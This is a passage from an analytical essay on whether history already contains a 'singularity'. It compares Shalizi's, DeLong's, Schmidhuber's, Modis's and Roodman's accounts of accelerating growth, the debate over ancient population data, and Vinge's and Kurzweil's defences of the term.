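Vinge has a historical analogy of his own, the one from his 1993 paper in which natural selection, human imagination and computer simulation are three successive stages, each much faster than the last. Vinge defended the analogy in 1998 in his replies to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, an online symposium, and said he could imagine one or two further stages. (Hanson had also invited DeLong and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, both of whom later wrote that the singularity was in the past, but neither contributed.)

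Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do, and raised two objections. Progress accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains kept running at the same speed, and computers became far faster during the twentieth century without much effect on growth. The first objection is more serious, because people began farming and industry with the brains they already had, so Vinge's stages leave out both. Hanson's own 2008 article suggests an answer to the second. Faster computers improve only one part of an economy, and they make little difference to the total while people still have to do most of the other work.

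### Shalizi's checklist

In his November 2010 blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, which he introduced as a "semi-crank pet notion", Shalizi declared that the singularity had already happened. He wrote that people call it the Industrial Revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He listed six features that people expect of a singularity and wrote "Check" after each, without giving evidence. Most of these features can still be compared with what happened between about 1750 and 1918.

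Shalizi begins with technological growth that is exponential but so unpredictable that even geniuses fail to extrapolate it. Growth did accelerate: according to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, which Bergman reproduces, average world income per person rose by about 8 per cent in the 120 years from 1700 and by 31 per cent in the 50 years from 1820. Shalizi does not name the geniuses, but Henry Adams would be an example. Adams wrote in the middle of the change, and he used a formula to calculate that human thought would reach its limit in 1921.

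The next item is a disorienting transformation of human life, including its ecology, mentality and social organisation. In 1750 most of the world's people worked on the land. By 1851, according to the census, just over half the population of England and Wales lived in towns. It is easy to grant that such a transformation took place in Britain, Germany or the United States, but much harder for most of Asia and Africa, where the majority still farmed in 1918.

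Shalizi also lists the annihilation of the old constraints of space and time. In 1866 a telegraph cable cut the time news took to cross the Atlantic from more than a week by ship to minutes. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson, who shares Shalizi's view, illustrates the change with his mother's life in Kentucky. When she was a girl, he writes, the nearest city was thirty miles away, an overnight trip by steamboat. She later flew to his wedding in New York in three hours, and shortly before she died she took a telephone call from Thailand. His example is good, but it doesn't fit Shalizi's date, because the radio broadcasts, television and air travel he describes came after 1918.

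The fusion of humanity and machines is the weakest item. Factory workers had to keep pace with their machines, and the Italian Futurists, who published their first manifesto in 1909, celebrated the union of man and motor. Shalizi writes of an "embrace" of the fusion, so he may have had the Futurists' enthusiasm in mind. If he meant anything like the physical merger that Kurzweil describes, it had not happened.

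The last two items are the creation of vast, inhuman systems of information-processing and control, by which Shalizi means markets and modern bureaucracies, and an "implacable" drive by those systems to draw in more of the world. Markets did expand, with exports rising from about 5 per cent of world output in 1870 to about 8 per cent in 1913, by Maddison's estimates. But after two wars and a depression, their share was lower in 1950 than in 1913, so "implacable" is too strong.

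### Why markets and bureaucracies are on the list

Shalizi's list describes a period of rapid industrial change. Because it includes markets and bureaucracies, it also describes something like the powerful non-human systems that people expect from artificial intelligence. Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell explained the idea more fully in the Knight Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek and on Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and early AI research.

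Farrell and Shalizi's argument starts from the limits of individual minds. In a small band of hunters, everyone can keep track of everyone else, but no one can keep track of millions of strangers. Large societies therefore need to compress what is going on into summaries simple enough to act on, which Farrell and Shalizi call coarse-grainings. A price is one example. When a harvest fails abroad and flour becomes more expensive, a baker uses less of it without having to know about the harvest. An official form is another example. A tax office records a family only as an income, an address and a number of children, and treats all families with the same entries alike. Markets and bureaucracies constantly produce such summaries and coordinate more activity than any individual could follow.

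On this view, these systems are inhuman because they depend on people but operate without regard for them. Someone who loses a job to a fall in prices, or a pension to a missing document, may be unable to find anyone who decided it. Shalizi says the systems treat even the people who operate them like "straw dogs", objects to discard after use. But he avoids describing the systems as hidden minds. He prefers "drive" to "purpose", because "purpose" sounds too human, and says the systems are not intelligent as people experience intelligence, "yet ceaselessly calculating".

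Other writers have adjusted the list of systems. The economist J. W. Mason, in *The Singularity Is Over*, would replace Shalizi's "self-regulating market system" with "capital" but otherwise agrees with every word. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, adds democracies, corporations, professions and ideologies, and calls them all "slow-AI" systems. He thinks the new machine versions differ mainly in speed and possibly in autonomy.

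The comparison with computers is reasonable, but Shalizi's word "creation" is less so. Farrell and Shalizi themselves call bureaucracy ancient, DeLong traces the pattern back to the Roman Empire, and prices are much older than 1750. These systems grew far larger in the nineteenth century, and far more of daily life came under them.

### DeLong's two stages

DeLong (2013) enthusiastically takes up Shalizi's claim in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, but his version divides the change into two stages. From 1750 to 1870, the British Industrial Revolution opened up the possibilities. From 1870 to 2010, people settled the patterns that human life will probably follow from now on. Before 1800, he argues, the economy changed so little over a century that historians could treat it as background. Afterwards it changed so fast that it became the main story.

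DeLong's best evidence is the change in the work people do. For most of history, nearly everyone farmed, herded, spun, wove, dug or built. In the richest places, few people now do any of these things, and those who do mostly control machines. Most people there teach, nurse, entertain, do research or manage one another. But he considers the change only half finished. When he wrote, at least a quarter of the world's people still lived in ways hard to distinguish from pre-industrial life, and only 5 per cent lived in countries with an average income above $40,000.

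DeLong measures the change with an index of technology, calculated as average world income times the square root of world population. Income alone would miss most progress before the industrial era, because better farming mainly supported more people instead of making them richer. Multiplying by the whole population would overstate progress, because additional people supply labour as well as consuming food. The square root is a compromise, and DeLong says in *The False Calm Before Steam* that he would not insist on it. The table shows his growth rates and what they imply for someone who lived to 70.

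| Period | Yearly growth in technology | Doubling time | Improvement over a 70-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1500 | 0.056% | about 1,240 years | 4% |
| 1500–1770 | 0.17% | about 410 years | 13% |
| 1770–1870 | 0.33% | about 210 years | 26% |
| Since 1870 | at least 2.1% | about 33 years | more than fourfold |

DeLong concludes that the great break came in 1870, when the growth rate rose more than sixfold. Opinion at the time gives him some support. In 1871 the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill published the last edition of his main economic treatise to appear in his lifetime. DeLong (2023) points out in *The Hinge of Human History* that Mill kept his judgement that mechanical inventions had not yet begun to produce the great changes in human destiny. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress*, DeLong says Mill had some reason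 to doubt that working-class wages had risen at all since 1800.

The 1870 date is less certain than it appears in the table. DeLong elsewhere gives the earlier growth rate as 0.45 per cent, though his index levels imply about 0.34. Maddison's figures for income per person show a large acceleration half a century earlier, from 0.067 per cent a year before 1820 to 0.542 per cent after it. Growth may also have accelerated continuously, without a distinct new mode, as Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* allows.

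### Whether it is over

Shalizi, Mason and Bisson think the singularity is already over. Bisson describes an S-shaped curve that began about 500 years ago with printing, steepened sharply around 1900 and has since flattened. He sees the airliner as a refinement of earlier aircraft, and the internet as a refinement of the telephone and television. He also thought computers would only ever tell people what people had told them to, which is no longer tenable. Mason says that innovation was slower in the past half-century than in any other since the late eighteenth century. He says this is true by any reasonable measure, but doesn't specify one.

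DeLong's index is evidence against this view, because it has doubled about once a generation from 1870 to the present. According to DeLong's *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, four-fifths of the economy becomes about 25 per cent more productive in a typical thirty-year period, while the remaining fifth becomes five times as productive. The fast-changing fifth changes from one period to the next, with some overlap, so few industries go long without rapid change.

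Distinguishing acceleration from speed resolves much of this disagreement. According to DeLong's figures, the speed of change rose sharply in the late nineteenth century and has stayed high, but it has not kept rising. The singularity therefore ended around the time Shalizi says if the term refers to the acceleration, but it is still going on if the term refers to the experience of living with very fast change.

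Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, quotes Shalizi's list but drops the claim about 1918. He instead describes a "Slow Singularity" that has been under way for over two centuries, with mechanisation, electricity, computers and AI as successive stages. Shalizi now seems to agree. In their joint paper, he and Farrell write that the Singularity began two centuries ago, and they treat AI as another stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution".

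### Objections to calling these breaks singularities

Most people would hardly call a transformation that takes two centuries a singularity. Vinge's hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours, while farming took millennia to spread. Brian Atkins, replying to Templeton, argued that people could look back on a hard takeoff and name the exact period in which everything changed, such as a hypothetical 75.8 hours in 2018. Nobody can do that for language or the steam engine. Atkins thought Templeton was really looking for a name for a slow singularity, which might be a different thing.

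Hanson answers that a transition's speed should be judged relative to the growth rate before it. The switch to farming took a few millennia, but the hunting economy before it had needed about 250,000 years to double. The switch to industry took a few centuries, and the farming economy had needed 900 years to double. This is a fair way to compare growth rates, but it does not measure how much change a person would see in one lifetime. In DeLong's table, someone born in 1770 who lived to 70 would have seen technology improve by about a quarter, which is noticeable but hardly a break in history. No single lifetime contained a transformation like the one Bisson's mother saw until after 1870.

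People in these periods could also still foresee a good deal. Victorian investors paid for railways that took years to build and decades to repay them. Even the long-run pace of growth was predictable, at least in hindsight. In 2000, Hanson fitted his models to the data up to 1900 and compared their predictions with the growth of the following century. The four-curve model predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. But Hanson already knew what kind of curve fitted, and the three-mode model he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth. Neither model could have predicted particular inventions such as antibiotics and television.

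Shalizi claims only that long-term extrapolation became impossible, which is consistent with people making sound plans for next year's cotton. Vinge had also lowered the standard by 1998, when he wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The industrial era can meet this weaker standard. Mill correctly expected machines to change human destiny, but he could not have described the world of 1970. The historical sense of "singularity" is stricter because it requires even the near future to become hard to predict, and there is little evidence that most people in 1850 or 1900 found it so.

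The most serious objection is that Vinge defines the singularity by superhuman intelligence, and the farmers and factory owners of the past were ordinary human beings. Hanson can reply that the effect on growth matters more. Growth rose at least sixtyfold at each of his two switches without any new kind of mind, and his next switch needs machines only as capable as people. This reply defends the historical sense of the word but does not address the AI sense, since the history of farming does not show what a superior intelligence would do.

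Shalizi's markets and bureaucracies come closer, because they handle more information than any person could. One of Vinge's four routes to the singularity was a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, and a market is a little like such a network, except that it has not woken up. It has no goals and cannot design a better market, so people have to do that. It therefore lacks the feedback that drives Good's intelligence explosion.

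Vinge compares the change he expects to "the rise of human life on Earth", when humans who could imagine and plan appeared. That is the only past break that plainly involved a new kind of mind. If language was part of that rise, as Templeton's example suggests, then there has been one earlier singularity in something close to the AI sense. It is also the one for which we have no growth figures, no agreed date and no accounts of what people expected.

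## Whether the historical record shows a singularity

A list of great events can appear to speed up toward the present only because its author remembers recent centuries better than distant ones. This is the sceptics' best argument against a historical singularity, because many of the curves that converge on the twenty-first century come from such lists. Estimates of population and output are harder to dismiss, but the older figures are so uncertain that people who have studied them disagree about whether they show one accelerating curve, a few separate jumps or no pattern.

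### Schmidhuber's list and the observer of 1525

In a 2006 paper, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes the case for convergence and then gives the best reason to doubt it. He takes 2040 as an end date and counts back in lifetimes of 80 years. He finds major chapters of the history books at 512, 256 and 128 lifetimes before the end date, and so on, with each interval half as long as the one before.

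| Years before 2040 | Approximate date | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 40,960 | 39,000 BC | Modern humans spread out from Africa |
| 20,480 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 10,240 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
| 5,120 | 3100 BC | Writing, first high civilisations |
| 2,560 | 520 BC | Greek science and democracy, major Asian religions |
| 1,280 | AD 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islam |
| 640 | 1400 | Mongol empire, Renaissance, European printing |
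| 320 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines |
| 160 | 1880 | Electricity, combustion engines, modern medicine |
| 80 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft |
| 40 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

Schmidhuber allows an error of roughly 10 per cent in each date, and his list depends on that margin. The entry for 1400, for example, covers events from the Mongol conquests of the thirteenth century to the Reformation in the sixteenth. The entry for 2000 includes a mathematical theory of AI that his own group had helped to develop, though he asks whether anyone will later count it as a milestone. The next turning point should have come around 2020. Candidates for that date, such as the pandemic or the first large language models, are easy to find, as they would be for almost any date.

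He also warns readers about his motives, since he was born in 1963, would very much like to see the convergence, and should not expect to live long past 2040.

He then imagines a historian in 1525. Printing had reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals keep halving, the next ones last 12 years, then 6, then 3 and so on, which add up to another 24 years. History should therefore have converged around 1540.

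Schmidhuber suggests that people may give equal amounts of memory to longer and longer stretches of the past as they look further back. Suppose a history book has one chapter on the period between one and two lifetimes ago, one on the period between two and four, and one on the period between four and eight. Its chapters will cover shorter periods closer to the author's own time, regardless of what happened in them. Kurzweil defended his chart of milestones by drawing on lists from several historians, but Schmidhuber points out that these historians were all contemporaries and so presumably shared the same bias.

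This explanation is testable. If the pattern comes from memory, lists from 1525, 1800 and 2006 should each converge soon after they were written. If the acceleration is real, old and new lists should converge on roughly the same date. Schmidhuber offers his historian of 1525 only as a possibility and doesn't cite any lists from the period. A history that really had accelerated would produce a list much like his, so memory bias doesn't refute the acceleration, but it does make a modern list of milestones very weak evidence for it.

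### Modis and the S-curve

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis accepts that change has accelerated but argues that it is about to slow down. About twenty years earlier, he condensed thirteen sources into 28 milestones, starting with the Big Bang and ending with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, both of which he dates to 1995. Kurzweil used the same data in *The Singularity Is Near* to support the opposite conclusion.

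Modis defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds to the world multiplied by the length of the calm that follows. He then assumes that all 28 are equally important, so the complexity added by each one depends only on the time until the next:

added complexity = constant / years until the next milestone

With the constant set to 1, the cluster Modis dates to 1950 (DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy) scores 1/45, or about 0.022, because the internet follows 45 years later. The wheel and writing score about 0.0004, because 2,470 years pass before the next cluster, which includes Greek democracy. "Complexity" here measures how closely the listed events are spaced, so any bias in which events people remember directly affects the scores. The dates are also imprecise, because most are averages over several events. Modis puts the invention of agriculture 19,200 years before 2000,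 almost twice as long ago as Schmidhuber does.

He adds up the scores and fits two curves to the running total. One is exponential. The other is logistic, the S-shaped curve of something that grows into a limited space:

total = L / (1 + e^(−kx))

L is the ceiling, k is the speed of growth and x is the distance from the midpoint. Well before the midpoint, e^(−kx) is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula is almost the same as the exponential L × e^(kx). Someone looking at data from an S-curve therefore cannot tell it from an exponential until the data get close to the midpoint.

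In Modis's data the two curves fit about equally well, except at the last point, where the exponential is too high. The logistic curve puts the 1995 milestone almost exactly at the midpoint, when change is fastest. The forecasts are very different:

| Next milestones | Dates |
|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
| Logistic curve | 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270, 2515 |

Modis plots his exponential curve by milestone number rather than by year, so the same curve is hyperbolic when plotted against calendar time. The interval between milestones roughly halves each time, so the milestones converge on a date of about 2022.

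Modis writes that none of the five milestones in the first row has appeared, because nothing since 1995 compares with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. This is a fair point against the exponential curve, but much weaker support for his own logistic curve, which differs from the exponential mainly because of one data point. A list drawn up today would probably also include the AI systems of the 2020s. That would be one milestone instead of the five the exponential curve predicted, but about a decade earlier than the first one predicted by the logistic curve. Modis suggests that a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology might count as the milestone of 2033.

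Modis has a more general reason to expect a slowdown. He thinks the complexity of the world will rise and then fall, as it does when cream is stirred into coffee. Before stirring, the cup is easy to describe, with cream on top and coffee below. Halfway through, the swirls are very hard to describe, and once the mixing is finished the cup is simple again. But the cup is a closed system, while the Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the sun and could go on becoming more complex for a very long time.

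Bellina and colleagues fit a hyperbola to Modis's list and get a singularity in about 2058, give or take 18 years. Modis dates his milestones in years before 2000, but Bellina and colleagues mistakenly treat them as years before 2020, which puts the internet in 2015. Correcting this moves the singularity to about 2038. Their fit to a similar list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives 2016, nine years before their paper came out.

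### How much anyone knows about ancient populations

Population and output should provide a better test, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of which events were important. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines where the numbers come from to test the claim, made by Kremer among others, that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century.

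Garfinkel found very little evidence for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Most economists take their early population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often". They often inferred population sizes from their view of the local economy, so using their figures to study how economies grow is somewhat circular.

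The standard figures for world population are about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. By these figures, the population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and about every 1,130 years afterwards, which is a clear acceleration. But if the true figure for AD 1 was one and a half times as high, or 255 million, the population doubled about every 1,670 years before AD 1 and every 2,030 years afterwards, which is a slowdown.

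An error of that size is quite possible. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, by the economist David Roodman (2020), uses a margin of error for world population of 75 per cent either way for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC, taken from a climate-modelling database. Roodman notes that published estimates rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but this agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because later authors copied or adjusted earlier figures.

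Garfinkel also looked at archaeological series, including some that estimate population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains in a region. He considers the best-grounded series at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. He concludes that growth certainly accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-off change explains this at least as well as a trend going back ten thousand years.

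The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argued that discarding them hardly helps the rival view, because the slow growth of those centuries had also been one of the main pieces of evidence against a continuous curve. The figures since 1500 are much better, and they show growth rising fairly steadily, which three separate exponentials fit badly. Three exponentials also have more adjustable parameters than one hyperbola, so they ought to fit better whether or not they are correct. In the radiocarbon data, a single break can be fitted to each region, but it falls at a different point each time. Christiano thought a continuous but noisy process would produce much the same pattern.

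Garfinkel answered that separate exponentials were only the neatest alternative. He thought growth in each era was more likely to have been irregular, with some rough upper limit.

Garfinkel's point about the data seems right, and it applies to Hanson's growth modes as much as to Kremer's hyperbola, since both depend on guesses about early populations. Christiano is right that our ignorance is no reason to favour sudden jumps in growth. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky still says that the past fits accelerating growth reasonably well, though ambiguously.

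### Roodman's model

Roodman has made the most careful attempt to fit a single curve. As Roodman explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language companion to his technical paper, he used estimates of gross world product. His series begins in 10,000 BC with $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 in 1990 dollars. It ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. At its core is the equation

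growth rate = s × Yᴮ

where Y is world product and s is a constant. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles, which is the claim that Garfinkel tested. In a comment under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that this was the wrong test, because any B above zero leads to infinity at a finite date.

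His own estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy then raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent, so each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only a little more than three times as long as the first.

Roodman also added random shocks, which earlier writers had mostly left out. A shock such as a plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, which affects all later growth. He ran the fitted model forward 10,000 times from 10,000 BC. In some runs the economy takes off thousands of years early, and in others it has still not taken off by AD 5000. The real figures stay mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these runs.

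He had hoped that the shocks would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable. But when he started the model from 2019, it gave a median date of 2047 for the economy to reach infinity, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that it never would. Those odds hold only if the equation is correct, which is in doubt.

The date depends on the data and on the quantity measured, as his results and those of Bellina and colleagues show.

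| Data | Fitted by | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| World product since 10,000 BC | Roodman | 2047 |
| World product since 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | Roodman | 2041 |
| World product since 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | Roodman | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BC | Roodman | 2175 |
| World product, 700–2018 | Bellina and colleagues | 2048 |
| World population, 1000–2020 | Bellina and colleagues | 2084 |

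Roodman tested whether errors in the ancient figures could be responsible. When he lowered all the figures by their margins of uncertainty, the date moved to 2050, and when he raised them it moved to 2043. This is reassuring about the date, but he moved all the figures in the same direction, so the test doesn't show what happens if one is too high and the next too low.

The model does less well on the million-year series. When Roodman started it from the earliest figure, about 98 per cent of the simulated histories never took off. He suggests that it may be a mistake to model the ages before and after language in the same way, and he prefers to start in 10,000 BC partly for that reason.

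Roodman's test of the model on the Industrial Revolution is more revealing. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and used it to predict the size of the economy in 1820. The actual figure, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions. He then did the same for later dates, each time using all the earlier data. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model now included the growth of the preceding decades. Since 1990, growth has been consistently slower than predicted.

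Growth rose too fast for the single curve in the nineteenth century and then stopped rising. If the curve were right, the results would be scattered evenly, without long runs of high or low values. A jump to a new and steadier rate would produce the observed pattern, so the best test of the single curve provides some of the best evidence for jumps. Roodman accepts much of this. In his reply to Garfinkel, he writes that growth may well accelerate in episodes and gives significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past.

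He adds that jumps would not rule out a singularity. If each growth mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and has a doubling time a hundred times shorter than the last, infinitely many modes would fit into a finite period. Hanson expects the next mode to have a doubling time of weeks. The mode after that could double the economy in hours or less.

Roodman regards the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable and could grow enormously or collapse. In one version of the model, he included natural resources that production gradually uses up. The economy took off as before, then exhausted the resources and fell to almost nothing.

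### What Charlemagne could have predicted

If a curve describes history, people in the past could have used it to predict the future. Von Foerster applied this test when he claimed that Charlemagne's forecast would have missed 2026 by no more than 300 years, and Napoleon's by no more than 30.

Bellina and colleagues cite the same exercise as evidence against such forecasts, but they misread it. In their version, Charlemagne would have expected the singularity in 300 years, around 1100, and Napoleon would have expected it in only 30. Charlemagne, like the historian of 1525, would then be an example of how the singularity always seems near. The original claim was almost the opposite, that even an early observer would have predicted roughly the right date.

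Neither paper sets out the calculation, but it can be done roughly from two population figures. On von Foerster's curve, 1 divided by the population falls at a constant rate, so two figures are enough to find the date when the curve reaches infinity. McEvedy and Jones estimate 170 million people in AD 1 and 220 million in 800, which gives a date around the year 3500. If the figure for AD 1 is 30 per cent too low, the population did not grow at all in those eight centuries, and an extrapolation made in Charlemagne's time would have given no date.

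Bellina and colleagues have better support for their claim that the date depends heavily on where the data end. Von Foerster's data ended in 1958 and gave a date of 2026, while theirs run to 2020 and give 2084. As population growth slows, each new fit moves the date later.

### Growth today

The world economy is growing by about 3 per cent a year, much more slowly than any of these curves requires. On a curve with Roodman's value of B, the growth rate is about 1.8 divided by the number of years left before the singularity. With 20 years left until 2047, growth should now be about 9 per cent a year. In his 1990 dollars, the curve puts world product in 2026 at about $140 trillion. Growth of 3 per cent a year since 2019 would have brought it to about $90 trillion.

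The hyperbola that Bellina and colleagues fit to world product has the same problem. They calculate that it implies growth of about 3.5 per cent in the year after 2018, close to the actual rate, but they omit a factor of two. A curve of that shape grows by about 7 per cent a year when it is 28 years before its singularity.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century fell far behind the long-term trend. Income per person in the United States has risen by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with very little change in pace. US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 and by about 2 per cent a year from then until 2025, which is close to the average since the Second World War.

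One of Roodman's colleagues argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that a single theory can explain both past acceleration and today's steady growth. If new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, an economy needs a steadily growing population to keep growing at a constant rate. On this theory, growth accelerated when higher output led to a larger population, and it became steady once that feedback ended.

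This fits the broad outline well, but the details less so. According to Roodman, US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept rising at much the same pace. Something else must have sustained income growth, perhaps the growing share of people who work in research.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what the economy should look like shortly before computers cause growth to explode, rather than extending a historical curve. His answer depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, especially labour. If they can do so easily, businesses will use more and more computing as it becomes cheaper, a growing share of national income will go to the owners of capital, and productivity will accelerate. Otherwise, the work that computers cannot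 do will hold back the rest of the economy, however cheap computing becomes.

Nordhaus checked US data for several such signs. Capital's share of income had risen, as the theory requires, but productivity growth had not accelerated, and most of the other signs were missing too. He concluded that no singularity was near. His method suits the AI sense of "singularity" better than fitting a curve to ancient populations does, because it tests the proposed cause directly. But it would give little warning of a sudden change. His data also predate the current generation of AI systems, so they cannot show how easily those systems replace workers.

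### What would separate the three views

Better figures for the period before 1500 would help most in deciding between these accounts of the past. World product roughly tripled between AD 1 and 1500, by the usual estimates. On Roodman's curve, the growth rate should therefore have risen by about 80 per cent over those centuries. On Hanson's account, it should have stayed about the same, because farming was the main growth mode throughout. If Garfinkel is right, it should have gone up and down without settling into either pattern. Researchers would need population estimates that don't assume anything about the economy and have much smaller errors than the present ones.

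The Americas and Eurasia developed independently for thousands of years, so comparing them would provide another test. A single accelerating process should appear in both regions, whereas if growth came in jumps, the jumps should coincide with the start of farming in each. Roodman considered this test but found the existing data inadequate. The series for the Americas is short and uncertain, and Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that studying it alone changes little.

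The next few decades may be more informative. If growth remains near 3 per cent into the 2040s, Roodman's curve will have failed in the same way as von Foerster's. Such growth would be weaker evidence against Hanson's view, because his estimates of when the next growth mode will begin are much less precise, and it would not count at all against the view that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off.

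A sharp rise in growth would be hard to interpret, because either a single curve or another jump could produce it. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman worked, have used growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year, about ten times the current rate, as a threshold for AI that transforms the economy. At that rate the economy would double every three or four years. A curve should pass through 5 and 10 per cent on the way, while a jump might skip them, but economists would have to watch several more doublings to tell the two apart. On a single curve, each doubling would take less time than the last, whereas after a jump the doubling time would settle at a new, shorter length.

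## The case for keeping the word

Most people who defend "singularity" as a name for a period of rapid change agree that nothing in history has ever become infinite and that nothing will. They argue that the word still fits, either because the metaphor never depended on infinity or because a careful definition can remove the suggestion of it. Some economists do use the word for an infinity, but only one in their equations.

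### Vinge's defence of the metaphor

Vinge defended the word in 1998, in an online symposium organised by Hanson. Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any part of it properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group who hoped technology would free people from ageing and other biological limits.

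In his replies to three commentators, Vinge said he did not mean that anything would become infinite. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from general relativity, and he assumed that physicists had borrowed it from mathematical modelling. To him it meant a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description.

In the simplest equations for shallow water, for example, the top of a wave approaching a beach travels faster than the bottom, so the front gets steeper until, at a definite moment, its slope is infinite. A real wave breaks instead, and an engineer needs different equations to describe the foam. The infinity exists only in the simple model, as it did in von Foerster's formula for population.

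Vinge agreed with Peter McCluskey that the greatest weakness of "singularity" as a "tag" was probably its suggestion that something is going infinite. He said he liked "the transcendence", which avoids that suggestion, but noted its religious associations. He also agreed with the researcher Anders Sandberg that people could reasonably use "singularity" in several ways, and said that von Neumann's use was the first he knew of.

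This defence is weak because simple models often fail. A forecast of oil prices can fail without anyone calling it a singularity, so the metaphor is not very informative until someone names the model. Vinge partly did this when he listed signs that his singularity was approaching. One was lasting technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving between industries. Another was that the best research organisations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers. Each would mean that a familiar rule about the economy had stopped holding, which people could check.

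### The wall and the surge

Four years later, the philosopher Max More, a founder of the transhumanist movement, offered a reading of the word that doesn't require a sudden break. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a written dialogue, he distinguishes three meanings. One is a "wall" or prediction horizon, past which people can say nothing useful about the future. Another, which he associates with the roboticist Hans Moravec, is a runaway acceleration of AI that leaves humans behind. The third, which More himself expects, is a "surge", in which progress continues to accelerate and transforms human life quickly but continuously.

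In a surge, the rate of change need not approach infinity. More still calls it a singularity because the transition would be very brief by historical standards and because people today would find the life that followed largely incomprehensible. He thought it could happen in stages, with some people further along than others, and that very long lives would probably come before superintelligence. He put the change between 2020 and 2100, most likely around the middle of the century, and warned against treating it as a form of salvation. In 1998, More had said he expected a surge and not a singularity. By 2002 his forecast was much the same, but he had broadened the word "singularity" to include a surge.

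Kurzweil accepted the idea and said that his laws of technological change implied at least a surge. He argued that a wall requires a moment of infinite change, while a surge is compatible with exponential growth. He also expected the prediction horizon to keep moving, because people would enhance their minds as they approached it. At every stage, someone would be able to understand what was happening, even if it was a superintelligence.

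Kurzweil used simple equations to show how small the difference between the two is. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the power of its computers. More powerful computers add to knowledge faster, so, leaving out constants, dW/dt = V. The result depends on how much computing power a given amount of knowledge provides.

Kurzweil began by assuming that power is proportional to knowledge, V = W. Knowledge then grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, as in his 2005 book, but nothing becomes infinite. (The solution he prints for this case is wrong, since it simplifies to a constant raised to the power t². The correct solution is the double exponential he describes.)

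Moravec thought this too pessimistic, because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. If one invention halves the computation a task needs and another doubles the number of circuits on a chip, together they make the computer four times as effective. He suggested V = eᵂ, which gives V = −1/t, where t is negative before the singularity and zero when V becomes infinite. After some discussion, he and Kurzweil agreed that this was too optimistic. But Kurzweil found that his own assumption also led to infinity if the resources devoted to computing grew in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power would then be W × W, giving dW/dt = W², the same equation that led to an infinite population in von Foerster's model.

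Moravec knew that the singularity appeared somewhere between V = W and V = W², but he found the cases in between hard to analyse. For powers of W, any power greater than 1 produces a singularity, as in Roodman's model of the economy. The table shows what happens if knowledge starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 per cent a year.

| Computing power proportional to | Knowledge after 9 years | Knowledge becomes infinite |
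|---|---|---|
| W | 2.5 | never |
| W¹·¹ | 2.6 | after 100 years |
| W¹·⁵ | 3.3 | after 20 years |
| W² | 10 | after 10 years |

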